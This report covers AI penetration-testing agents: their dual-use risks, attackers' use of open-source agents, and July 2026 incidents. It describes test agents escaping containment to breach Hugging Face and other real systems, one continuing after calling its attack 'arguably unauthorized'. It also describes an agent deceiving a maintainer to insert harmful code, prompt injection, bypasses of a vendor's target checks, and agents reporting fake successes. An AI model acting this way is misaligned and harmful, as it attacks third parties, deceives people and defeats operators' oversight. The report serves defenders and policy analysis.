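# AI security-testing agents that can be turned to attack: dual-use risk, safeguards and disclosure

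## What a testing agent learns about the system it tests

An AI security-testing agent looks for weaknesses in software and networks, choosing and carrying out its own steps. Companies run these agents on their own websites, products and internal networks to find weaknesses before criminals do. Human specialists and simpler automatic tools did this work first, and most of the vocabulary comes from them.

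The specialists' main exercise is the penetration test, an authorised attempt to break into a system to find and fix its weaknesses. Testers use "the same tools and techniques as an adversary might", according to *CHECK penetration testing*, by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. A weakness, also called a flaw or vulnerability, is something a person may exploit on purpose or trigger by accident, according to the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency. An exploit is a working way to use a flaw to gain access or cause harm. The scope of a test is the set of systems and actions that the owner has authorised. Testers settle it before they start, in a document that Radack (2008), in *Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, calls the rules of engagement. Without the owner's permission, the same activity is a crime in most countries.

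Penetration testing is dual-use, meaning it can serve both protective and harmful ends. Testers use largely the same methods as attackers, but they have permission and aim to protect the system.

NIST's 2008 *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* divides a penetration test into four phases. In planning, testers and management agree on the rules. In discovery, testers gather information about the machines, services and software versions and compare it with lists of known flaws. In the attack phase, they try to exploit the suspected flaws to confirm whether they are real. Reporting runs alongside the other phases. A successful attack usually exposes more of the system, so testers return to discovery with what they have learned. Most tests look for combinations of flaws, because several small ones together can give more access than any single one.

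Testing a system takes skilled people a long time. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual price of a full test at $2,500 to $50,000 and reports that firms limit about 71% of tests to a single week. Given the cost and the risk of damage, NIST thought that testing once a year might be enough. A system that changes every day therefore goes mostly untested, and companies are selling testing agents to meet that need.

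### The model, the scaffold and the map

A testing agent is built around a large language model, an AI that produces text and code in response to text. The model can describe a test, but it needs a scaffold to run one. The scaffold is ordinary software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions.

*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) breaks an agent's work into a loop of eight stages. The agent reads the task, retrieves relevant information, reasons about it, plans, selects an action, executes it, observes the result and reviews its own output before the next round. Simple agents skip the planning and the review. The survey also grades agents by how much they may do without a person's approval, from level 0, where the agent only recommends, to level 3, where it works from start to finish nearly alone. The same model can operate at any level, depending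 on the permission it is given.

A long test produces far more information than a model can hold in its context. PentestGPT, a research system from 2024, handled this by keeping an outside record of what it had tried and found, and what to explore next. According to *Big Enough to Break Out* (2026), the record helped PentestGPT beat plain language models on 13 practice machines, though it still lost track of its work in long sessions. Most later designers reached the same conclusion, which *Thinking in Graphs* (2026) sums up as "state must live outside the model". Peng and colleagues compared 13 open-source testing systems and also found that memory management was a key factor in performance.

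That outside record is the system map, the agent's account of a system's parts, connections, access rights and suspected weaknesses. It is often a graph, with points for the parts and lines for the links between them. The survey *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) lists hosts, services, vulnerabilities and dependencies among the contents of such graphs.

*Environment-Grounded Multi-Agent Workflow for Autonomous Penetration Testing* (Somma, Großpointner and colleagues, 2026) describes three cooperating agents that map a simulated factory with robots as they test it. One agent plans a list of tasks, another turns each task into a command and runs it, and the third records the results in a graph. The third agent adds a point for each new machine and attaches later findings to that point, noting the task that produced each one. The planner reads the updated graph before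 writing its next list. The system completed its exercise in all five runs, which is a small sample in a small artificial network, but the design is easy to follow and fairly typical.

Somma and colleagues value the graph partly because a reviewer overseeing the agent can use it to reconstruct the complete path of an attack. They withheld their code from general release for ethical reasons.

### A small web shop

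In an invented example, the owner of an online ceramics shop with six employees runs a testing agent on it over a weekend. By Monday the map might contain these entries.

| Part | What the map records | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Shop website | Open to the public; its software version; sends orders to the order database and card payments to the payment service | In scope, no flaw found |
| Order database | Names, addresses and past orders of 9,000 customers; accepts requests from the website and the old admin page | In scope, no flaw found |
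| Payment service | Belongs to another company; handles charges and refunds for the shop | Out of scope, link noted, nothing tested |
| Old admin page | Still online two years after the staff moved to a new one; no updates since | Suspected weakness |
| Shared credential | One login that the website, the old admin page and the shop's payment account all use | Confirmed weakness |

Each row is unremarkable on its own, since many small firms have a forgotten page or reuse a login. The problem is visible only when someone reads the rows together and sees that an unmaintained page shares a login with the customer records and with the account that moves money. No employee knew all of this. The developer who built the page had left, and the bookkeeper who set up the payment account had never heard of the page.

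The agent's map of the system gives the owner a short list of repairs. Taking down the old page and giving each part of the system its own login would fix the worst of the problem within days.

A thief who obtained the same file could skip the discovery phase, which is slow and involves a lot of probing that an alert defender may notice. The file would show which parts of the shop matter, which of them nobody watches, and how they connect. If anything, the thief gains more from it than the owner, who could have pieced much of it together by asking around. The owner must also deal with every weakness, while a thief needs only one combination that works.

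The severity of the loss would depend on what else the agent stores. A map can note that a shared login exists without containing the password. But a deployer, meaning the organisation that runs a testing agent on systems it owns or has permission to test, often gives the agent much more than a web address. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing company, lists target addresses, authentication details, source code and documentation among what customers give its testing agent. When it put the service on general sale, AWS (2026) said that the findings include severity scores and steps for reproducing each flaw. A developer needs those steps to check a repair, but they would also save an attacker the work of writing an exploit.

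The map loses value to a thief as parts of it go out of date. Once the shop retires the old page, that entry no longer applies, although the layout of the rest stays accurate for longer. Some findings may also be wrong from the start, which wastes the owner's time as well as the thief's. Peng and colleagues gave their 13 systems exercises in which a hidden string of text, a "flag", proves a successful break-in. Eight of the 13 reported a flag that was not real at least once.

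None of this is unique to AI. In 2008, Radack was already telling organisations to store and send information about their vulnerabilities securely, and to destroy it when they no longer needed it. An organisation can destroy the report of a yearly test once it has made the repairs. That is harder with an agent that tests continuously, because the agent works better if it can consult last week's map of the system. AWS now sells a related product that combines information about a customer's code, running systems, identities and network paths in a single "security graph", which its software uses to judge which flaws matter most. Because such a graph is complete and current, it is both useful to the customer and worth stealing.

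### What separates an agent from a scanner

Automated security tools existed long before language models. A vulnerability scanner such as Nessus compares a system with a list of known flaws and reports possible matches. Metasploit supplies ready-made exploits, and its operator chooses one and its target. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see which make it crash. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, argue that testing agents differ from these tools because their behaviour, impact and users are indeterminate.

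Indeterminate behaviour means that nobody can list in advance what the agent will do, or fully explain it afterwards. Two runs of an agent on the same system may take different routes, whereas two runs of Nessus give much the same output. The model's explanation of a step may also be invented afterwards. An agent that was a harmless prototype when published can become a capable one without a change to its code, because a user can swap in a newer model. Happe and Cito saw the success rate of their own research agent, Cochise, rise by a factor of 16 to 25 with the models that came out around November 2025.

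Happe and colleagues use "indeterminate impact" to mean that the possible consequences are open-ended. An exploit for one flaw in one product can do a limited range of things, and its author can warn the product's maker before publishing. An agent has a general goal, a set of tools and no particular victim, so its author has no specific party to warn. The damage can also spread beyond the target. During tests of their models' hacking ability, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of their closed test environments and compromised other organisations' services. These incidents became public in July 2026.

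The indeterminate users are the people who could not have done this before. A professional tester trains for years and learns the profession's ethics in the process, while someone who types a request to an agent skips both. Peng and colleagues offer some support for this concern. With only minimal instructions, two general-purpose coding agents, Kimi CLI and Claude Code, scored 72 and 69 on the common benchmark, ahead of most of the systems that specialists had built for the task. Shahriar and colleagues found that agents' offensive power comes from the scaffold, since the bare model often refuses the same request. The two findings are consistent if a general scaffold is enough, because coding agents already include one.

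Happe and colleagues claim that, "to our knowledge", no earlier class of attack tool had all of these properties at once, though they do not say that any one of them is new. They test this claim against the older tools.

| Tool | Behaviour | Impact | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzer | Open: nobody knows what it will find | Bounded: it produces findings that do nothing by themselves | Bounded: it needs a defender's computing resources |
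| Nessus in a power plant | Bounded: it runs fixed checks | Open: delicate equipment may fail | Bounded: few people can get in |
| Metasploit | Bounded: it has a curated set of exploits | Bounded: the operator picks the target | Open: it put exploits in many more hands |
| Testing agent | Open | Open | Open |

The pattern matters because a limit in one column can make up for a missing limit in another, but not when every column is open. For example, a dangerous scanner is tolerable if only the plant's engineers can run it.

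The table has two problems. The main barrier to attacking with fuzzers was the skill needed to turn a crash into an exploit. Computing resources kept few people out, because free fuzzers run on an ordinary laptop. An agent can supply some of the missing skill, so this correction strengthens the argument. The Nessus row is a bigger problem. The plant's fence and the tester's contract limit the scanner there, not anything in Nessus itself, and they would limit an agent in the same way. Happe and colleagues are comparing a scanner under its usual restrictions with an agent under none.

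The table leaves out one precedent, the human penetration tester. Human testers improvise, and NIST warned in 2008 that even experienced ones can never fully eliminate the risk of damage. Happe and colleagues make a similar comparison when they liken building an agent to teaching a class of students. Their small numbers and their training kept human testers in check. An agent has much of a human tester's freedom of action, but it can be copied.

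On that reading, the claim of novelty holds up for an agent that anyone can download and run with a model of their choice, but it is weaker for one that a company keeps private and supervises. The security firm Rapid7 describes such a system in *Formalizing Red Teaming Offensive Methodology as a Multi-Agent AI Architecture* (2026). The software checks every action against the authorised scope, fixed scripts do the mechanical work, and a human tester approves each test on a live system. These measures restore limits in all the columns, as long as the people in charge mean well. Happe and colleagues point out that a criminal with the same software would approve everything.

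### How a seller checks who owns the target

A company that sells a testing agent to the public has to limit how customers use it, usually by making them prove that they own the target. AWS does this with its Security Agent, which went on general sale in March 2026 and became part of a larger product called Continuum in June. The agent costs $50 per task-hour and can test applications in Amazon's cloud, in other companies' clouds or on customers' own premises, so it could in principle test almost anything on the internet.

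Before a test, the customer registers the target's domain (its web name) and proves control of it. For a public site, according to AWS's *Enable an application domain for penetration testing*, the customer can either add a record supplied by AWS to the domain's entry in the internet's address directory (DNS) or place a file with a unique token on the web server. For an application on a private network, AWS checks that the domain name leads to a private address. Proof for a main domain also covers its subdomains. A customer who has permission to test a system but cannot complete the check can send AWS staff a written justification and ask for manual approval. Pensar, a smaller vendor, uses the same two checks for public sites, and its *Verifying Domains* lists preventing abuse and providing evidence of authorisation among its reasons.

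These checks stop the casual abuser who types in a stranger's address, but they are not a guarantee. IANS's *Researcher Manipulates AWS AI Pentester Beyond Authorized Targets* (2026) reports that researcher Richard Fan got the AWS agent to test websites outside his control.

Even when a check works as intended, it doesn't establish permission to test. The ceramics shop can prove that it controls its own domain, but that gives it no right to test the payment service, which belongs to someone else. This is why the map lists the payment service only as a link. The check also can't distinguish an owner who wants repairs from a disgruntled employee who has the right password.

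### Five ways the agent becomes a danger

A testing agent can end up serving an attacker, or doing an attacker's kind of damage, in five ways:

- Other people use the same tool, since anyone can download an open-source agent such as CyberStrikeAI, one of the 13 that Peng and colleagues compared.
- Outsiders copy its records and get the map without having to run an agent at all.
- Hostile content misdirects it through prompt injection, which is text placed in material an AI reads so that the AI treats it as an instruction.
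- It leaves its scope unprompted, because a route to its goal happens to run through a system that nobody authorised.
- An insider misuses it, with a valid login and a plausible reason to be looking.

The ceramics shop has some control over most of these dangers. It decides where the map is stored, what the agent may touch and which of its six employees can start a test. It can't control who else downloads the same agent, and it would face that danger even if it had never run a test.

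## How attackers have used published testing agents

The best documented of these five dangers is that other people will use the same tool. In autumn 2026, security companies and government agencies described many break-ins by attackers who had downloaded free testing agents, mainly Cairn, CyberStrikeAI and ARTEX. Much of the evidence comes from some attackers' own servers, which they had left open to the internet.

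### The Cairn campaign against online shops

Cairn is a free program in which AI agents work from a starting point toward a goal, both set by the user. The agents alternate between recording what they have found and choosing what to try next. They share their findings on a board, where a person can also leave hints. If the starting point is a company's website and the goal is to get into it, Cairn works as a testing agent and the board becomes a map of the system.

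Users follow the agent's work on a web page called a panel, and some leave it open to anyone who finds the address. Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, searched for these open panels and described them in *Inside Cairn* (2026). Some belonged to legitimate testers, but more than 20 probably belonged to attackers. Fourteen of these appeared to come from one Chinese-speaking group and held more than 1,100 projects.

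Reuters reviewed records of what seems to be the same operation. Its story, published in Claims Journal as *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), describes a single hacker who began on 25 September with instructions of fewer than 100 Chinese characters. The agents targeted online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. By mid-October they had tried more than 1,200 sites and broken into those of more than 100 companies. A successful break-in typically took about 23 hours.

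The victims included the farm-equipment maker Deere, which told Reuters that it had taken "necessary remediation actions" and had no sign that anyone had reached sensitive information. The home-appliance maker SharkNinja said the attacker had got into a separate site that held only product support information. The engine maker Cummins was looking into a report about a site that an outside supplier runs for it. Two smaller businesses also acknowledged break-ins, and the other victims did not reply. Because the SharkNinja and Cummins sites were separate or run by a supplier, a count of 100 breached companies doesn't mean that the agents reached the central systems of all 100.

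Cairn's author, who goes by "le1xia0", did not immediately answer Reuters' questions. The author wrote on X that the platform "was not designed for hacking attacks" and that harmful use was not the intention. Cairn is a general problem solver, and its basic design is not specific to security.

### What each break-in cost

Fagerland estimated that the campaign used about $5,000 worth of tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge for their models. That is about $4 for each of the 1,200 sites targeted, or $50 for each of the 100 successful break-ins, including the cost of failed attempts. About 8% of attempts succeeded. These figures are rough because the counts of sites and break-ins are minimums and the $5,000 is an estimate.

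The attacker's costs are still very low. A break-in cost about as much as AWS charges for one task-hour of its testing agent. At 23 hours each, the 100 successful attempts would have taken one person about 2,300 hours, or more than a year of full-time work. The agents completed them in three weeks, along with about 1,100 failed attempts.

The $5,000 covers only the models. The attacker also had to pay for servers, prepare lists of targets, keep 14 panels running and find a way to make money from the access. Fagerland thinks the aim was to get lasting access to the shops' payment systems and profit from it later. Nobody has published how much the later theft earned, and Reuters could not establish how much data the attacker took. The cost to the victims is also unknown, although one company's investigation and repairs could easily cost more than the attacker spent on the models.

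The number of successes is uncertain because it comes largely from what the agents recorded on the panels, and Peng and colleagues found that testing agents sometimes report successes that never happened. Outside confirmation exists for four or five of the 100 companies. If a fifth of the recorded successes were false, the cost of a real one would rise from $50 to about $63, which would hardly change an attacker's plans.

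A harder problem is that Fagerland could watch only the attackers who had left their panels open. Most of the comparable panels in the search required a login. Careful attackers may be more skilled and succeed more often, or they may pick harder targets and succeed less often, so it is unclear whether the 8% success rate is too high or too low. The sample probably exaggerates Cairn's share of the problem, because Cairn's panels were among the most neglected that Fagerland found.

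Fagerland saw no obvious state activity and assumed state hackers would know how to secure a panel. Later findings make that assumption doubtful. In November, Amazon described an open Cairn installation belonging to an attacker it linked to China, though such a link does not always mean a government directs the attacker.

### Attacks on selected organisations

A Cairn user targeted particular organisations, unlike the attacker of the online shops, to whom one shop was as good as another. *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026), a report by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, covers 25 operations in August and September against at least 19 organisations. The attackers gained access or took data at 10 of these organisations, according to Mirko Zorz's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source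 AI pentest framework* (2026).

Seven of the targets were in the semiconductor and advanced manufacturing supply chain, three worked in defence or defence policy, and four were human rights or civil society groups. Unit 42 believes with moderate confidence that the attackers were gathering intelligence for Chinese interests, and that one person or a small team ran the whole operation.

Cairn's records showed access to more than a million members' records at a US teachers' union. At an industry standards body, the attackers overwrote a live ballot document and gained control over voting functions. They also created administrator accounts at a semiconductor company. The operations ran on Chinese models from Zhipu and DeepSeek, neither of which refused the work.

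The success rate here was about 50%, compared with 8% for the online shops. The two figures measure different things, because Unit 42 counted organisations, some of which the attackers tried more than once, and included data theft as well as entry. The attackers also put more effort into each target. They switched to a stronger DeepSeek model when a weaker one failed, and for at least one company they gave the agents information collected beforehand.

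The case Amazon documented is the most technically unusual. From 8 September, an attacker used Cairn against universities in East Asia outside mainland China. Zeljka Zorz (2026) reports in *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* that the agents spent nearly a full day failing to get into one university's servers, then found a zero-day, a flaw for which the software's maker has not yet issued a fix, in a program for analysing medical images. They went from studying that program to exploiting it in about 11 minutes. Amazon was the fourth security company in about two months to document the misuse of Cairn.

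### CyberStrikeAI and ARTEX

CyberStrikeAI was an open-source testing agent until November, when its new owner, the Chinese security company ThreatBook, withdrew it. Earlier in the year, attackers had used it against Fortinet firewalls. In October it appeared in Japan, where a series of companies had announced data leaks. The security firm Trend Micro investigated whether AI had played a part and published its findings as *ARTEXだけではない* (2026), or "Not only ARTEX".

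TrendAI, Trend Micro's business division, examined three servers that attackers had left exposed. One ran CyberStrikeAI, with 44 agents sharing the work. At least 19 organisations, 16 or more of them in Japan, underwent what TrendAI called "validation activity", according to The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026). This means the agents checked suspected weaknesses, but how many organisations they breached, if any, is not known. The total matches the 19 in Unit 42's study only by coincidence. The software wrote a report on each organisation in a standard format with an index of evidence, much as a paying client would expect.

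The Russian security company Kaspersky found that attackers had used CyberStrikeAI in a campaign against schools and other educational organisations in Africa and Latin America. They used it after gaining entry, and it helped them take control of entire networks, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026).

ARTEX is a similar tool published by a Chinese-speaking developer for "learning and research". *サイバー攻撃AIツール「ARTEX」とは* (Murata, 2026) reports that attackers used it against about 20 Japanese companies and that altered copies have spread since the developer withdrew the original. Investigators identified eight Japanese firms that had disclosed breaches, according to *ARTEX AI Tool Linked to Cyberattacks on Japanese Companies* (eSecurity Planet, 2026). They found ARTEX on the attackers' servers, which is good evidence that the attackers had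 it but weaker evidence that it caused each of those breaches.

The best indication of scale comes from a Japanese-led investigation, which found about 1,000 servers that attackers had probably used for AI-driven attacks since October, most of them hosting ARTEX or something like it, according to The Straits Times' *Japan-led probe finds 1,000 servers likely used for AI-driven cyberattacks* (2026). Japan's computer emergency centre, JPCERT/CC, was tracking 600 to 700 of the servers. They could belong to far fewer than 1,000 people, since the group that Fagerland followed ran 14 panels by itself.

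### The Swiss and Italian warnings

On 24 November, Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre reported the first confirmed attacks with AI agents in the country. The victims included operators of critical infrastructure, such as suppliers of power or water. The agency wrote in *Cyberattacks involving AI agents* that the attackers had got into the victim's systems in every case it knew of.

Two days later the agency's director, Florian Schütz, gave the Swiss broadcaster SRF a slightly different count: five confirmed cases, of which four had succeeded. Three of the five targets were infrastructure operators, and the attackers got into two of those. Schütz added that there had been no major outages. *Switzerland confirms first AI agent cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (Constantin, 2026) reports both counts. SRF gave no reason for the change. A failed attack may have come to light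 after the notice, or the agency may have reclassified a case it had first counted as a success. Four out of five is the better figure to use because the later count is more specific.

The Swiss figure of four in five is still ten times the success rate of the campaign against the online shops. Most of that gap probably comes from the difference in sources. Fagerland and Reuters could read the attacker's records, which list the failures. The Swiss agency relies on reports from victims, and a company whose defences held may never notice or report the attempt. The Swiss figure therefore can't be used to estimate how likely an attack on a company is to succeed.

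The Swiss NCSC also reported that the number of agents such as ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI it could see on the internet had almost doubled since October. Some of these presumably belong to legitimate testers, since attackers and testers use the same software and both leave it exposed.

Italy's national cybersecurity agency issued a warning on the same day as the Swiss. It described fast, automated campaigns and published six basic rules for securing infrastructure, according to Sky TG24's *Cybersecurity, come proteggere le aziende dagli attacchi hacker AI* (2026). The agency's director, Andrea Quacivi, urged chief executives and senior officials to deal at once with their "technological debt", meaning old systems they have put off replacing. Quacivi said in Sky TG24's *Attacchi hacker in Italia, trovate tracce d'azione di agenti AI* (2026) that such debt could now be fatal.

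CSIRT Italia, the Italian incident response team, reported seeing agents combine several minor weaknesses into a serious one and change their approach when a defence stopped them. A criminal with thousands of possible targets would rarely have bothered with a difficult one, but an agent can spend a day on each target.

### What people still did

A person started each of these attacks, though headlines about autonomous hacking tend to leave that person out. How much the person did varies a good deal from case to case.

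| Case | What people did | What the AI did |
|---|---|---|
| Online shops | Set the goal and the rules for picking targets | Studied each site, found a weakness and broke in |
| Semiconductor, defence and civil society groups | Picked the organisations, chose the models and supplied some information | Carried out operations lasting from 20 minutes to more than 50 hours |
| East Asian universities | Supplied the addresses and the goal, then directed the agents to a second university | Kept trying for most of a day and found the unknown flaw |
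| Educational organisations | Brought in the agent once they had a way in | Helped extend that access to the whole network |
| Theft from a Japanese mapping server | Led the attack over 24 days | Sped up planning and tool writing |
| Attacks on network equipment | Ran at least six campaigns | Wrote tools and scripts |

The last two rows come from the other servers TrendAI examined, where attackers used AI as an assistant and did most of the work themselves. TrendAI found no evidence connecting the operators of the three servers. The cases vary so much that "AI-driven attack" can describe anything from a campaign that runs for weeks with almost no supervision to a skilled hacker who has a model write scripts.

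People chose the purpose in every case, but not always the individual victims. The attacker who targeted online shops appears to have used a separate automated process to find shops with 200,000 to 1.5 million visits and check that they were taking orders. A person chose these criteria, and the software selected the shops that met them.

People also still seem to do most of the work of turning access into money, but the evidence is thin because the researchers were watching the agents' panels, not the markets where criminals sell access. Reuters reports that one attacker, a Cairn user, tried to delegate this step too by having the agents rob a cryptocurrency exchange.

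How attackers divide work between people and agents affects what a defender can hope to disrupt. An agent can multiply the harm people do even if it still depends on them for its goals. When one person had to work through each break-in, that person's hours limited the number of victims. The attackers Unit 42 described, at most a small team, had 19 organisations under attack within two weeks.

### How much skill the attackers needed

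Happe and colleagues worry that testing agents will give hacking skills to people who lack them. Some of the evidence fits, since the attacker on the online shops wrote very little and left the panels unlocked, neither of which suggests an expert. But the agents' work impressed Fagerland, who has almost three decades of experience. In one case, they found nothing wrong with a large company's main site, located a related system and, after hours of trial and error, reported getting in through a subtle weakness there. "It's not script kiddie stuff," Fagerland told Reuters, using the industry's term for people who run others' tools without understanding them.

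The security company CrowdStrike compared four groups of attackers, two with elaborate scaffolds and two with simple ones. The groups with simple scaffolds still got into "numerous organizations". CrowdStrike concluded that the main obstacle to running such a campaign at scale is the token budget rather than the engineering (Geller, 2026, *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions*). The company expects low-skilled hackers to become much more dangerous over the next 12 months.

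If the price of tokens is the obstacle for attackers, it is a small one at $50 per break-in, and they can avoid most of it by running agents at someone else's expense. The operator behind the mapping-server theft was also targeting companies' AI systems, apparently to get large amounts of model capacity cheaply.

Nobody has publicly identified the operators, so this evidence doesn't prove that novices carried out the attacks. Several of the operators were clearly skilled. The attackers Unit 42 described had modified Cairn and added attack capabilities that the public version lacks. TrendAI judged that the operator behind the network-equipment attacks was experienced. Whoever attacked the online shops must have had someone who could build the automatic supply of targets, even if that person was careless about locking panels.

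The cases support only the conclusion that one person can now run far more break-ins than before and needs less skill for each. It is still unclear whether many people with no relevant background are succeeding. Novices' failed attempts leave little for researchers to find.

### Old weaknesses and new ones

Defenders who studied these attacks mostly describe familiar weaknesses. The Swiss agency names default or easily guessed passwords and known flaws in systems connected to the internet. Unit 42 found that AI had raised the number of attacks and the range of targets without making the attacks more complex. TrendAI said "the work still consists of looking for unlocked doors", but attackers can now try thousands of them at once. Schütz pointed out that an agent "cannot get into a system" that has no flaw.

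"Familiar" covers two situations. Some victims ran software with a published flaw and had not installed the fix. Others had made a common mistake in their own website or settings, such as a faulty check on who may log in. Such mistakes have been known for decades, but nobody had found these particular ones, so there was no fix to install. Unit 42's list of causes includes both situations. Installing updates promptly deals with the published flaws, but someone has to look for the mistakes in a company's own systems, which is the job that testing agents do for their owners.

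Nobody has published a breakdown of the successful attacks by cause, so the claim that old weaknesses explain most of them rests on the investigators' judgement. That judgement is plausible, since several teams reached it separately from different evidence. The university case is the clearest exception. The agents tried the ordinary weaknesses first, but none let them in. After almost a day, they found a flaw that no update available at the time could have fixed, although it was a long-known type of programming error.

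Fewer than one in ten of the online shops fell to an attacker willing to spend about $4 on each, so ordinary precautions probably do stop many of these attempts. The Swiss NCSC recommends six:

- **Fewer exposed systems:** Take systems off the internet if they needn't be there, and restrict who can reach the rest.
- **Fast updates:** Install critical fixes on internet-facing systems within 24 hours of their release.
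- **Stronger logins:** Require a second proof of identity, or a passkey, for every internal service that staff can reach from outside.
- **Minimal access rights:** Give each person and program only the access it needs.
- **Monitoring:** Watch for unusual behaviour and unusual movements of data.
- **Regular penetration tests:** Have the organisation's own staff or an outside specialist look for weaknesses.

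The ceramics shop could manage most of this, starting with the repairs its map showed were needed. The shop is probably too small to have met the 200,000-visit minimum in the campaign against online shops, but at $4 per attempt, the next attacker has little reason to set a minimum.

The 24-hour deadline will be hardest for a business with six employees and no technical staff. Many larger organisations will struggle too, because they normally test an update before installing it in case it breaks something. The agency reasons that agents need only a fraction of the time a person would take to find and exploit a vulnerable system. A company that used to have weeks before anyone tried a newly published flaw on its systems may now have a day or two.

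## Setting the agent's targets, permissions and stopping rules

A company that runs a testing agent has to configure it carefully, because the agent itself can do damage. In July 2026, agents under test at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that measures what AI models can do, acted against outside systems and people. All three employ specialists in this kind of work, and their mistakes are relevant to most of the choices a company makes before a test.

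### Three incidents in July 2026

OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability on ExploitGym, a difficult set of exercises, without some of the safeguards its public products have. The agents left their permitted environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the exercises. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. In an update to its first statement, OpenAI (2026) added that they had also got into four accounts on four other services. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were responsible. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data.

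The news led Anthropic to search more than 141,000 records of its own tests, and on 30 July it disclosed three incidents. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. But a misunderstanding with Irregular, its testing partner, had left the internet connected, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026). The models mistook real systems for part of the exercise. According to Alspach's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (2026), one got into a live database, another published a harmful software package that 15 real systems downloaded, and a third scanned about 9,000 targets.

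Anthropic notified the three organisations involved and found no evidence of lasting harm or stolen sensitive information. It suspended every hacking test that could reach the public internet. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the company had found a fourth case by September. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* says Meta has reported a similar incident, also tied to Irregular's testing.

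AISI's incident, from 25 to 28 July, was different because AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public open-source project by deceiving its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI has found no real-world harm. It ended the runs within about an hour of discovering the problem and paused its riskiest tests. On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that most testing could resume, with tighter internet controls, live monitoring and redesigned tests.

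Nine of AISI's ten bad runs involved Anthropic's Mythos 5. AISI ran that model 43 times, so about one in five of its runs was bad. That rate is a poor guide to ordinary use because AISI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour and had set up some of the tasks wrongly. Later agents also found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind, so the runs were not independent.

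### Written permission and the law

A deployer first needs written permission from everyone who owns a part of the system. The ceramics shop rents its web server from one company and takes payments through another, so the shop owner's permission covers only some of what the shop depends on. The large cloud companies publish rules that let customers test much of what they rent without asking, but forbid some tests, such as flooding a service with traffic. Many smaller suppliers have no such rules, so the deployer has to ask them.

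Asking a supplier for permission to test its systems takes time, and the supplier may refuse. Excluding those systems is quicker and usually sensible for a first test, but it leaves the connections between the company's systems and the supplier's untested. If a supplier's security staff call to ask about strange traffic, someone has failed to get the supplier's signed permission.

Testing without a signed scope can also have criminal consequences. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes intentional access to a computer without authorisation, and Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 punishes access that a person knows to be unauthorised. These offences depend on what a person intended or knew, so it is unclear how they apply to a deployer whose agent went out of scope on its own. A signed scope helps show that the deployer meant to stay within it, but it would help less if the deployer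 had already seen the agent go out of scope and ran it again unchanged.

Researchers who test other people's products without permission have some protection in the United States. In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. It defined such research as work done solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, with the results used mainly to improve security. The policy doesn't bind state prosecutors or prevent a company from suing. A researcher who ran an agent on someone else's live system would struggle to show that the work was designed to avoid harm, because the agent's actions are hard to predict.

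A careless test can lead to other legal trouble. In November, California sued OpenAI under its unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable". The state alleges that OpenAI's agents escaped containment more than 80 times (Katz, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*). In August, a coalition of state attorneys general had demanded that OpenAI preserve its records and stop such tests until it could show they were safe (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

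California's frontier AI law did not require OpenAI to report the incident. According to the public broadcaster KQED, the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes safety tests of this kind.

### The list of targets and how to enforce it

A short list of named systems limits the agent to targets the deployer chose, but it leaves out any the deployer has forgotten, such as the ceramics shop's old admin page. A broader scope, such as everything under the shop's domain name, would include that page but might also include an address that leads to a supplier's server. One compromise is to let the agent search public records widely and have a person approve each new system before the agent tests it. The limits aren't working if the map contains test results for a system that nobody approved. If months of testing never turn up an unfamiliar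 system, the list may be too narrow.

The deployer can write the list of permitted targets into the agent's instructions or enforce it in the network, so that connections to anything else fail. A network rule is stronger because it blocks the connection whatever the model concludes, while the model has to interpret written instructions and may give its goal more weight. *When Red-Teaming Agentic AI, the System Can Help Red-Team Itself* (2026), from ZwillGen, a law firm that sells tests of AI agents, describes limits that exist only as instructions as one of the faults the firm's testers keep finding. Agents can reinterpret or work around such limits, and some can overwrite them.

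The July incidents show that instructions can fail to constrain an agent. One of OpenAI's agents noted that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and continued, while others recognized what was happening and refused to join in. In Anthropic's tests, the instructions gave the models a false description of their environment, and the models acted on it. Hostile text on a website being tested can also override an agent's instructions.

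Good instructions still help a lot. OpenAI later measured how often its models tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. That might be enough for a single test, but a deployer who runs an agent daily on hundreds of systems should still expect an occasional lapse and needs a network rule to contain it.

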